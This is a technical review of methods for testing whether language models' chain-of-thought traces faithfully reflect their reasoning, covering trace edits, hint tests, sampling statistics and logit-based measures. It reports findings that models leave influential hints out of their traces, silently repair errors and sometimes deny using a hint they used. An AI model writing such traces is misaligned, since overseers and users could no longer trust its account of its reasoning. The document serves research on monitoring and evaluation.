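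Testers can guard against this by working out beforehand which answer the edited trace should lead to. If the answer should stay the same, the edit can't test anything. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses traces of running computer programs, where every change to the trace has exactly one correct consequence. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, use artificial arithmetic and logic tasks for the same reason. Ordinary questions seldom allow such precision, and even arithmetic edits can give misleading results when the answer options are fixed. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, the original answer was 7.2%, and a planted mistake led the model to 6%, which was not an option. The model picked 4.67%, so the answer changed. But 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%, so a model that chose the nearest option would have kept its original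 answer and seemed to ignore the edit. The planted "10% of 60 is 8" avoids this problem because it leads exactly to option C.

A model may also notice the mistake and repair it. This is now a serious problem, because developers train reasoning models to check their own work. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved and disturbed each model's own trace at five points. The seven kinds of disturbance included wrong steps, invented facts and random characters. They sampled eight continuations of each altered trace and counted a model as robust if at least five reached the right answer. Most models were almost perfectly robust in most conditions, though robustness was lower for smaller models and early edits. Treating every unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithfulness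 would have flagged nearly all of these traces.

Repair is usually easy to spot in the regenerated text, because the model writes something like "wait" or "let me check" and the trace gets longer, sometimes more than three times as long. A model that does this is clearly reading its own steps, so an unchanged answer shouldn't be treated as evidence of unfaithfulness. If the tester asks for an immediate answer, the model writes no continuation, so any repair stays hidden.

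Sometimes the model corrects an inserted error without saying so. After "10% of 60 is 8", it might write "60 + 6 = 66" and carry on. The new trace then misreports how the model got its answer, since the answer doesn't follow from the text. The implications for the original trace are less clear, because the model can evidently find the 6 without reading it but may still have read it the first time.

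### RFEval's stricter definition

RFEval tries to separate open repair from silent repair. It contains 7,186 problems from seven areas, including maths, code, law and scientific paper review. Each problem comes with a flawed argument for a specific wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote the arguments, GPT-5 screened them, and human reviewers checked a sample. Han and colleagues first let a model answer normally, then ran it again with the flawed argument placed at the start of its reasoning for it to continue. A judge model extracted the conclusion that each part of the output supported.

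They call a model's reasoning on a problem faithful if it meets three conditions:

- In the normal run, the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion, or the model explains why it changed its mind.
- The same holds in the second run, including the passage from the planted argument to the model's own words.
- The conclusion of the model's reasoning, or its final answer, differs between the two runs.

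The analysis includes only cases in which the planted argument opposes the model's original conclusion, since otherwise nobody could tell whether the argument had any influence. About 73% of cases met this requirement overall, but only 47% did in paper review.

Across twelve open reasoning models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Qwen3-32B had the highest share of faithful results (73%), and gpt-oss-120b had one of the lowest (27.5%). The most common failure was an inconsistency in the second run. Faithfulness was lowest on code (24%) and maths (28%) and highest on legal questions (70%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to fix any error before it can finish a maths problem, and that models often do so silently. After they controlled for differences between models and tasks, faithfulness had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.09), so Bentham and colleagues' objection is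 weaker here.

Taken literally, however, the third condition makes an open and correct repair count as unfaithful. Suppose the planted argument ends at 68 and the model in the jacket example writes "wait, 10% of 60 is 6, not 8", then answers B. It meets the second condition because it explains the change, but fails the third because its conclusion and answer both match the normal run. Such cases may not distort the totals much, since inconsistency accounts for most of the failures, but the definition would be a poor rule for judging one trace.

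RFEval also inserts an argument from another model and leaves the original trace unedited. It therefore tests how a model handles reasoning on a given problem. Finding out whether a particular step in a trace mattered still requires editing that step.

### When a changed answer misleads

An edit can change the answer just because the text is unfamiliar to the model. A sentence in another model's style, or an error this model would never make, may have this effect whether or not the model relied on the original step. You can often tell from the new answer. For example, a model that followed "10% of 60 is 8" would pick C, so if it picks A or D, the unfamiliar text probably caused the change.

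A better check is a placebo edit, which changes the wording as much as the real edit but keeps the meaning. Pan and Pan include such edits in their tasks. For the jacket, the tester could replace step 3 with "a tenth of 60 comes to 6". If the answer changes about as often after this edit as after the planted mistake, the mistake itself isn't causing the changes.

Even a paraphrase intended as a neutral control can affect the answer. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered accuracy, partly because the rewritten text lost the expressions of doubt that prompt a model to check its work. A changed answer after an accurate paraphrase is therefore poor evidence that the original wording contained a hidden code.

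Testers often run their edits only on correctly answered questions, as von Recum and colleagues did. That affects what counts as a normal response. Pan and Pan measured how often models moved to the correct new answer after an edit, first on all traces and then only on those whose original answer was right. For their main model, GLM-5.3, the second rate was 7.4 percentage points higher. In general the gap is

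gap = Cov(*A*, *R*) / P(*R* = 1),

where *A* is 1 if the model responds correctly to the edit and *R* is 1 if its original answer was right. Suppose 60 of 100 traces have right answers and 48 of those respond correctly, compared with 20 of the 40 with wrong answers. The overall rate is 68%, but the rate among right answers is 80%. The covariance is 0.48 - 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.072, and dividing by 0.60 gives the gap of 12 points. A tester who learned from right answers to expect 80% would be too quick to flag wrong ones.

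### From one changed answer to a change rate

Sampling noise can mislead because the answer may change without any edit, or stay the same by chance after an edit that usually changes it. Repeating the unedited run shows whether the answer varies without an edit.

Suppose the tester replaces step 3 with "10% of 60 is 8" and has the model finish the trace 20 times. The model gives an answer other than B in 14 runs, a change rate of 70%. As a control, the tester cuts the original trace at the same point, keeps the correct step 3, and has the model finish it 20 times. The model gives an answer other than B in 2 of these runs, or 10%. The estimated effect of the edit is 70 - 10 = 60 percentage points.

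The standard error of that difference is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 20) ≈ 0.12,

which gives a rough 95% interval of 36 to 84 points. The edit clearly matters. But a tester who had run it only once would have had a 30% chance of seeing B again and calling the trace unfaithful.

If only 6 of the 20 edited runs had changed, the effect would be 20 points, with an interval from about -4 to 44. That interval is too wide for a verdict, and halving its width would take about four times as many runs.

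Setting the model to choose its most likely word every time, as Han and colleagues did, makes the answer repeatable but not robust, because two options may be almost equally likely and a trivial rewording could change which one the model picks. The result also applies only to the edit tested, however many times the tester repeats it. Testing four different mistakes five times each would give broader evidence than testing one mistake 20 times, provided the tester reports the rate of changed answers for each. Recording how many of the changed answers were the expected C would also be useful.

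Classifying a trace as faithful or unfaithful from its change rate requires a cut-off checked against labelled traces. A change rate of 70% does not mean that the trace has a 30% chance of being unfaithful.

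## Changing the prompt and checking whether the trace admits it

Trace edits can show whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. They can't show what else the answer depended on, such as a remark in the prompt that the trace leaves out. The hint test looks for influences of that kind. Suppose a user adds "I think it's B" to the jacket question, and the model writes the usual four steps ending at 66. A tester then:

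1. asks the question without the hint and records the answer;
2. asks it with the hint, and records the answer and the trace;
3. checks whether the answer moved to the hinted option;
4. checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

If the model answers A without the remark and B with it, the remark seems to have changed the answer, although the trace contains only arithmetic. The four possible outcomes support different verdicts:

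| Answer moves to the hint? | Trace mentions the hint? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful about the hint, if the trace gives it as a reason; the other steps may still mislead |
| Yes | No | Suspected unfaithful |
| No | Yes | None; the model may have considered the hint and rejected it |
| No | No | None; the hint may have had no effect |

A trace can faithfully report a bad reason for an answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told small open models that the user's dog favoured one option. One model wrote, "So the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is."

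*Lie to Me* counts an answer as moved only if the model switches from its unhinted answer to the hinted one, so a switch to a third option doesn't count. The test also gives no information when the model already picks the hinted answer without the hint.

The result applies to the trace the model wrote with the hint in its prompt. If the original prompt contained a hint, such as a remark by the user, the tester can remove it and learn something about the original trace. If the original prompt had no hint, adding one makes the model write a new trace. When the new trace doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer, this shows that the model can leave out such an influence, but not that it left anything out of the original trace.

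### From two reasoning models to twelve

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me*, they planted biases in the prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or an answer credited to an authority. The biases shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

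*Lie to Me* extended this to twelve open reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions from a broad academic exam (MMLU) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). Each hint pointed to a wrong option. Depending on the model, 20% to 45% of answers changed to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the traces acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to the number of parameters a model used.

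The table shows the share of traces that two of Young's classifiers counted as acknowledging each of the five text hints. One classifier is the phrase search backed by a panel of judge models. The other is Sonnet, which checks whether the trace gives the hint as a reason.

| What the hint claims | Answers moved | Phrases and panel | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
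| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A data tag lists C as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects C | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got C from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint reorders the options so that the wrong answer always comes first. It moved only 186 answers, and there is no added text for a trace to mention.)

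### Two classifiers, two conclusions

*Lie to Me* concludes from Sonnet's figures that models are least open about hints that apply social pressure, meaning those from the professor and the earlier conversation. But under the other classifier, which uses the phrases and panel, models acknowledge the professor's hint more often than any other. Young found that of the 885 professor traces on which the two classifiers disagreed, 883 counted as faithful only under the phrases and panel.

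The choice of classifier also affects which model looks best. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B comes first of twelve with the phrases and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. These results, from the same traces, contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that rankings remain stable across the two classifiers. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study but 74.8% or 94.8% in *Lie to Me*, depending on the classifier. Part of that difference must come from the hints, which *Lie to Me* worded more explicitly, and part may come from a newer version of the model.

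A judge that agrees well with people overall can still be bad at identifying traces that mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, report that their judge matched their own labels 80% of the time. But it found only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the traces it picked out mentioned the hint. Since few traces mentioned the hint, the judge could reach 80% agreement mostly by labeling traces as not mentioning it.

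The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. Many reasoning models write a long "thinking" section followed by a short reply to the user. A rough keyword search in *Lie to Me* found the hint in about 87.5% of thinking sections but only 28.6% of replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A tester who sees only the replies will flag many cases where the model mentioned the hint while thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found no acknowledgement in either place in 11.8% of influenced cases.

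These problems are easier to handle for one trace than for ten thousand, because the tester can read the trace. It helps to record separately whether the trace mentions the hint and whether it gives the hint as a reason. A trace that says "the professor suggests B, and my calculation also gives B" would get a yes for the first and a no for the second, which is more informative than either classifier's verdict.

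### One changed answer is weak evidence

The hint may not have caused the change in the answer. Angdembay and colleagues collected hint-induced traces, but Llama solved 59% of the questions when asked once more without the hint. It failed both of two fresh attempts on only 25% of the questions, and Qwen did so on 29%.

Let *p*₀ be the chance of the hinted answer without the hint and *p*₁ the chance with it. Assume that the hint never pushes the model away from the option it names. Then, among the hinted runs that end in that option, the share that would have ended elsewhere without the hint is

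(*p*₁ - *p*₀) / *p*₁.

For the Llama questions, *p*₀ averages about 0.59 and *p*₁ can't exceed 1, so the hint made the difference in at most about 41% of the traces. Llama's chance of failing also varies between questions. If it were 41% for every question, Llama would have failed only about 17% of them twice, but it failed 25% twice. Some labels are therefore much more reliable than others, and finding out which requires asking each question repeatedly.

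The 59% figure doesn't apply to every hint test. Angdembay and colleagues used hints that pointed to the right answer, which a model often finds on a second try. *Lie to Me* used hints that pointed to wrong options, which a good model seldom picks by chance. *CRoS* (2026) goes further by using only questions the model answered correctly without the hint and asking them in an open-ended format, so that a guess is unlikely to match the hint.

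*Lie to Me* also ran its models without random sampling, but near-ties between options are still a problem, as they are for trace edits. In the hint test, the placebo is a sentence of similar length that favours no option, such as "I found this question in an old magazine."

### Asking many times

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. They kept only the questions on which the hint raised the share of responses giving the hinted answer by more than ten percentage points.

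In the jacket example, suppose the model picks B in 15 of 50 runs without the remark and in 40 of 50 runs with it. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 33 to 67, so the remark clearly has an effect. But by the formula above, the remark changed the answer to B in only 62.5% of the runs that included it and ended in B. In the rest, the model would have picked B anyway. Even after 100 runs, the tester can't be sure which group a particular trace belongs to.

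Guo and colleagues measured this kind of effect with 200 to 500 runs per condition on three small open models. They expressed the probability *p* of the hinted answer as log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 - *p*)). On average, a hint from a given source raised the log-odds by about the same amount whatever the starting probability, at least between 10% and 90%. The professor's hint had the most influence, and the dog's had about as much as a friend's.

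The table works out what an increase of 1 would mean for a tester who runs the question just once each way.

| Chance of hinted answer, no hint | Chance with hint | Pairs of runs that show a move to the hint | Same, if the hint had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 21% | 9% |
| 50% | 73% | 37% | 25% |
| 90% | 96% | 10% | 9% |

In the middle row, a quarter of all pairs would show a move even if the model ignored the hint. In the bottom row, the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart. A change of answer is stronger evidence that the hint had an effect when the model rarely gives the hinted answer without it, and measuring this requires repeated runs without the hint.

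### Replaying the same randomness

Coupled sampling comes closer to testing an individual trace. A model scores every candidate token, and a random draw then picks the next token. The Gumbel-max trick makes the draw by adding a separate random number to each score and choosing the token with the highest total. A tester who saves the random numbers can delete the hint and rerun the model with the same numbers, so that only the prompt differs.

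Suppose that, with the hint, the final letter B scores 2.0 and C scores 1.5, and the random numbers added to them are 0.1 and 0.2. B wins by 2.1 to 1.7. If B's score falls to 1.0 without the hint and the random numbers stay the same, C wins by 1.7 to 1.1, so the hint made the difference in this draw. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this method keeps the original token unless the change in the prompt shifts the odds against it. This removes many of the differences that would arise by chance between two independent runs. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to changes inside the model, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies it to changes in a prompt for writing student essays.

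Angdembay and colleagues state that they did not couple their runs. Coupling requires the model's token scores and control over the sampling. It also becomes less useful as the two texts diverge, because the saved numbers then apply to different sentences. The result also depends on the Gumbel scheme, which is one of several ways to link two runs, and no experiment on the model can confirm that it is the right one. Repeated sampling is more practical for most testers.

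### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that omitting a hint that changed the answer doesn't by itself make a trace unfaithful. A model's computation involves a huge number of small influences, and any readable account has to leave most of them out. They say the hint test treats incomplete accounts as if they were false.

Researchers first ran the usual hint test on three small open models, and it marked at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then replaced those traces with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. In those cases, the model had evidently been using the trace, even though the trace didn't mention the hint.

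They also split the hint's effect into direct and indirect effects. The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability when the hint is added but the trace written without it is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the trace written with it is used. With a professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three models. That alone is not very surprising, because a trace that ends by arguing for B will make B more likely in any prompt.

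Macar and colleagues' version of this experiment is more convincing. They took 40 traces that had followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning it, and cut each one off after every sentence in turn. They then gave each partial trace to the same model without the hint and had it finish the reasoning 100 times. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the partial traces got longer. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, so such a trace isn't simply a justification for an answer the model had already fixed.

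Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and measured how often at least one of *k* traces mentioned the hint. For Google's Gemma model and the professor's hint, this reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16, which they take as a sign that the single traces were merely incomplete. But the measure can only rise as *k* grows. If just 13% of traces mention the professor, at least one of 16 will mention him about 89% of the time (1 - 0.87¹⁶), and the single trace a user receives will still omit him 87% of the time. The curves for less obvious hints stayed nearly flat, which Zaman and Srivastava see as evidence against pure chance, but a mention rate close to zero would also produce a nearly flat curve.

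An omitted cause can still mislead the reader even if every written step influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview a job candidate, using the same CV under names typical of Black or white men and women. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified made a rejection more likely. But the candidate's name affected which considerations came up, and traces almost never mention such biases. A recruiter reading the trace would learn that "overqualified" contributed to the decision but would miss the influence of the name, which might be illegal.

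*Lie to Me* cites work by Meek and colleagues that similarly distinguishes a faithful trace from one that a monitor can use. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) adds that a monitor can also fail on a trace that reports the reasoning well. Incompleteness doesn't excuse a false denial, either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings that models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint.

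Both sides have a point, and much of their disagreement goes away once the tester reports how much the hint changed the chance of the answer. If the hint raised the chance of B from 78% to 80%, leaving it out of the trace is harmless compression, but if it raised the chance from 30% to 80%, leaving it out hides the main reason for the answer. Saying that the trace omits a hint that had this larger effect is also easier to defend than saying that the trace is unfaithful.

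### Influences nobody planted

A hint test covers only the cues the tester thought to add or remove. If the second jacket model had memorised 66 from its training data, the tester would have no remark to delete, and all six hints in *Lie to Me* could leave the model's answer unchanged. Passing the test means only that the tested hints had no unmentioned effect.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect one kind of influence without planting anything in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked yes-or-no questions in pairs with opposite answers. For the jacket, a pair might be "Is the final price more than 65 pounds?" and "Is 65 pounds more than the final price?" A model that answers yes to both, with tidy arithmetic each time, may be favouring "yes" for reasons that neither trace mentions.

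They wrote 4,834 such pairs, mostly comparing facts such as locations or release dates, and sampled ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

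The second and third conditions help separate a consistent bias from ordinary mistakes. The share of pairs flagged ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Sampling ten answers per question left some noise. When Arcuschin and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question for the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

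In one flagged pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said no in 198 of 200 runs, explaining in one trace that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 runs. In one trace for this question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

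The second trace looks like the unfaithful one, but the test can't establish that, because its result applies to the pair. The first trace argues soundly for a true answer, but the model may have reached that answer through the argument or through its bias towards "no". Arcuschin and colleagues also allow for a more innocent explanation, that different wording leads the model to recall different facts. The method needs a question with a clear logical opposite, which rules out most of what people ask a model. It also detects only influences that push the model towards the same word both times.

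## Reading the model's probabilities as it reasons

Trace edits and hint tests detect an effect only when the answer changes. If deleting a step from the jacket trace lowers the probability of B from 0.97 to 0.60, the model will still answer B most of the time, and a single run will probably show no effect. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can read that drop directly instead of estimating it from twenty runs. Most probability-based measures record quite precisely how strongly the answer depends on the written steps, but this dependence has turned out to be a poor guide to whether a trace is faithful.

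### From logits to probabilities

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token it could write a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the model is about to give its letter for the jacket question, and the logits are 2 for A, 4 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. Their exponentials are 7.4, 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 84.8 if those of all other tokens are negligible. B therefore gets a probability of 54.6/84.8, or 0.64, and C gets 0.24. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit would leave them unchanged.

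The tester cuts a trace partway through, as in early answering, to see which answer the model favours at that point. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, 2025) then add an instruction to answer from the reasoning so far. Angdembay and colleagues instead insert the words "The single best answer is option (" and look at the letter that follows. Both groups rescale the answer letters' probabilities to add up to 100%. This makes different points in a trace comparable, but it can make a model look more decided than it is. If the four letters have a combined probability of only 1%, and B has 0.9%, rescaling raises B to 90%.

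### Five measures and their intended readings

**Answer tracing**, as Shen and colleagues define it, follows the probability of the model's final answer *a* as the steps are added one by one:

Δᵢ = *p*(*a* | *c*₁…*c*ᵢ) - *p*(*a* | *c*₁…*c*ᵢ₋₁)

The tester reads the probability before the first step and after each later one, and takes the differences. In a faithful trace the answer should become more probable as the steps accumulate. If it hardly moves, the model may have settled on it beforehand. (Shen and colleagues literally ask for an increasing trend in Δᵢ, which would require each step to add more than the last. They probably mean that the probability itself should rise.)

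The **step-removal score** deletes steps instead of adding them. For a trace *C* with *T* steps, it is

(1/*T*) Σᵢ | *P*(*a* | *C*) - *P*(*a* | *C* without step *i*) |.

The tester measures the answer's probability after the full trace, then deletes one step at a time, restoring each before deleting the next, and measures the probability after each deletion. The score is the average change from the full trace. A high score should mean that the model used its steps, and a low score that it didn't need them. The procedure behind FaithCoT-Bench's scores is slightly uncertain, because the release includes the scores but not the code that computed them. When Angdembay and colleagues rebuilt the procedure from its description, their scores for 30 traces correlated with the released scores at 0.71.

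Angdembay and colleagues use "answer-tracing" for this second quantity, while Shen and colleagues use it for the first. Comparing the two papers' results for "answer tracing" therefore means comparing a measure that adds steps with one that deletes them.

**Prefix instability** looks at all the answer options, not just the final answer. If *p*ₜ is the list of option probabilities after *t* steps, it is

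(1/(*T* - 1)) Σₜ ‖*p*ₜ - *p*ₜ₋₁‖₁, for *t* = 2 to *T*.

The double bars mean the tester adds up the absolute changes across all options. Low instability should raise suspicion for the same reason a flat answer-tracing curve does. The sum starts at the second step, so it leaves out any change caused by the first step.

**Information gain** asks whether the trace has anything to do with the question. The tester runs the model over the finished trace twice, once with the question in front of it and once without, and records the probability of each token. The formula is

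IG = *H*(*C*) - *H*(*C* | *q*), where *H*(*C*) = -Σᵢ *p*(*c*ᵢ) log *p*(*c*ᵢ).

Each *p*(*c*ᵢ) is the probability of a token given the earlier ones, and *H*(*C* | *q*) is the same sum with the question included. A high gain should mean that the question shaped the reasoning. This might catch a spurious chain that goes off topic, but it can't separate the two jacket models, because "25% of 80 is 20" is much easier to predict after reading the question, whichever model wrote it.

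The formula can also lower the gain when the question makes a token more likely. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, sums over every token the model could have written, but this formula counts only the tokens it did write. Each token contributes -*p* log *p*, which is largest when *p* is about 0.37. If the question raises a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.40, the term grows from 0.15 to 0.37 and the gain falls by 0.22. Using -log *p* alone would avoid this problem.

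**Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to the model:

exp(-(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*c*ᵢ)).

A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. FaithCoT-Bench includes perplexity only as a baseline, using fluency as a proxy for faithfulness. The proxy is weak because a model's own writing tends to have low perplexity whether or not it is faithful. Perplexity seems more useful for screening edits. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* allowed a planted mistake in a maths trace only if it raised the model's perplexity by no more than 50%. This reduces the risk that the answer changes merely because the edited text is improbable under the model.

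### A rising curve and a flat one

Here is answer tracing on the jacket question, with invented numbers for the probability of B:

| | Before any step | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Second model | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The first model's changes are 0.04, 0.07, 0.37 and 0.19. The largest is at step 3, which calculates the tax and leaves only an addition to do. The second model gains just 0.04 over the whole trace. If the other options lose exactly what B gains, prefix instability is 0.42 for the first model and 0.02 for the second.

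The first curve is taken as a sign that the model reasoned, and the second that it rationalised. But the second curve would look the same if the question were easy. If the model does a sum internally and then writes it down, its trace is a fair description of how it got the answer. Tests that edit the trace have the same problem.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results suggest that the shape of the curve depends partly on the question. They traced the probabilities of eight open models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly ones where written reasoning helps little, such as commonsense questions. Ordinary chat models usually produced flat curves. The same models' curves moved more on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, though often without leading to a better answer. A flat curve on some questions therefore doesn't show that a model rationalises in general.

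The type of model mattered even more. Distilled models, which are trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model (here DeepSeek-R1), ended with a different answer from their initial one in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for chat models and 24% for full reasoning models. The distilled models' curves often rose sharply near the end, frequently on the last step, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the whole chain was necessary. But the last step often states the result, such as "60 + 6 = 66", so a late jump could also mean that the model is just reading the answer from that step.

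They also combined the curves with a hint test, using a professor's suggestion and a data tag that contained an answer. They expected traces that hid the hint to have flat curves, because the hint should have settled the answer before the model wrote anything. For the small distilled models, this was often wrong. Their traces moved steadily towards the hinted answer without ever acknowledging the hint, and traces that did acknowledge it had similar curves. In the full reasoning models the curves were mostly flat, as expected, but they were also flat when the trace openly credited the hint. A rising curve can thus belong to an unfaithful trace and a flat one to a trace that is honest about the hint. (These are average curves, so single traces may vary a good deal around them.)

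When a single trace gives a flat curve, a tester can learn more by editing the prompt than by studying the curve. Suppose the prompt includes the user's remark "I think it's B", and removing it lowers the second model's starting probability from 0.93 to 0.30. Then the remark explains the early confidence, and the tester can check whether the trace mentions it. If the starting probability stays at 0.93, either the question is easy for the model or the model has memorized the answer. Changing the price to 120 pounds and adjusting the options would help distinguish these cases, because a model that can do the sum should still start out confident.

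### Measuring the lead in logits

A model's probabilities barely change once it is nearly certain, even if its logits change a lot. With two options, a lead of 5 in the logits gives a probability of 0.993, and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995. A planted mistake could therefore halve the lead from 10 to 5 and lower the probability by less than 0.01. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* introduces normalized logit difference decay (NLDD), which avoids this problem by using the logits directly.

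The tester takes a trace with a correct answer and changes one step, for example from "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs". They delete everything after that step and compare the correct answer's lead over its best rival before and after:

LD = (logit of the correct answer - highest logit of any other token) / *S*

NLDD = 100 × (LD for the clean trace - LD for the altered trace) / |LD for the clean trace|

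*S* is the typical spread of the model's logits, measured on unaltered traces. Suppose that after the clean jacket trace, answer B has a logit of 14, the next-highest answer has 8, and *S* is 3. The clean LD is 2. With the planted "10% of 60 is 8", B falls to 9 and C rises to 12, so the LD is -1 and the NLDD is 150. A score of 0 means the mistake had no effect, 100 means it reduced B's lead to zero, and above 100 means another answer is now ahead. A negative score means the mistake made the model more confident in the right answer.

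*S* divides both leads, so it cancels out of the final score. In the example, (6 + 3)/6 gives 150% whatever *S* is. *S* was meant to make different models comparable, but dividing by the clean lead does that instead. It also means that a trace with a very small clean lead can get an enormous score from a trivial change, and the study excluded only leads below one millionth.

The study applied NLDD to three small open models, with 100 problems for each task:

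| Model | NLDD, logic puzzles | NLDD, school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | -52.5 | 61.5 |

(The paper's prose swaps the Llama and DeepSeek figures for the logic puzzles, but both of its tables match the figures given here.) All three models got at least 99% of these problems right, so their accuracy didn't show how much they relied on their steps.

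The paper treats Gemma's negative score, the most striking result, as a sign of post-hoc rationalisation, but the wording of the planted mistakes may also contribute. The logic puzzles ask whether, for example, Sam is a wumpus, and the mistakes turn "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus". When the right answer is "False", a denial like this could push the model towards it. This can't be the full explanation, because the other two models had positive scores on the same kind of puzzle.

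The paper also reports that the "reasoning horizon", the step where a mistake does the most damage, comes 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps contribute little. But in its own table, the horizon is within that range for only three of the nine combinations of model and task (the third task was matching brackets). Across all nine, it ranges from 63% to 100%.

In a single trace, a low NLDD score at a given step may mean that the earlier steps had already settled the answer, as the paper acknowledges. Unless the tester also cuts the clean trace at the same point, the score will mix the effect of the mistake with the effect of losing the later steps. The study reports averages and has no faithfulness labels, so nobody knows which NLDD value should count as unfaithful.

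### Following information from the prompt to the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from a simple picture. In faithful reasoning, whatever matters in the prompt reaches the answer through the trace. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut straight from prompt to answer. They derive three requirements for a faithful trace:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace contains enough information to determine the answer.
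- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing.
- **Necessity:** the model really uses the trace, so changing it would change the answer.

To measure sufficiency, the tester gives a second model only the trace and measures the entropy of that model's guesses about the answer, with lower entropy indicating a more sufficient trace. Both jacket traces would score equally well, since "60 + 6 = 66" gives the answer.

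The other two requirements each have a masking measure. A model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, and the tester can block the answer's attention to the prompt *P* or to the trace *C*. They then compare the answer probabilities with and without the block, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ:

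KL-DE = *D*(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *C*))

KL-Nec = *D*(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*))

A faithful trace should have a low KL-DE, because removing the prompt hardly changes the answer's probabilities, and a high KL-Nec, because removing the trace does change them. The invented curves above can illustrate KL-Nec if all the options other than B are counted as one. Removing the trace lowers the first model's probability of B from 0.97 back to 0.30, which gives a KL-Nec of 1.04. The second model's probability falls back to 0.93, which gives a KL-Nec of 0.02.

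The gradient measures calculate, without blocking anything, how much a tiny change in each token's representation would affect the model's probability for its answer, then add up these sensitivities. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total and Grad-Nec is the trace's share. If Grad-DE is 30% and Grad-Nec is 60%, the answer's own tokens account for the remaining 10%. Each share is a sum over tokens, so a long trace may get a high Grad-Nec partly because of its length.

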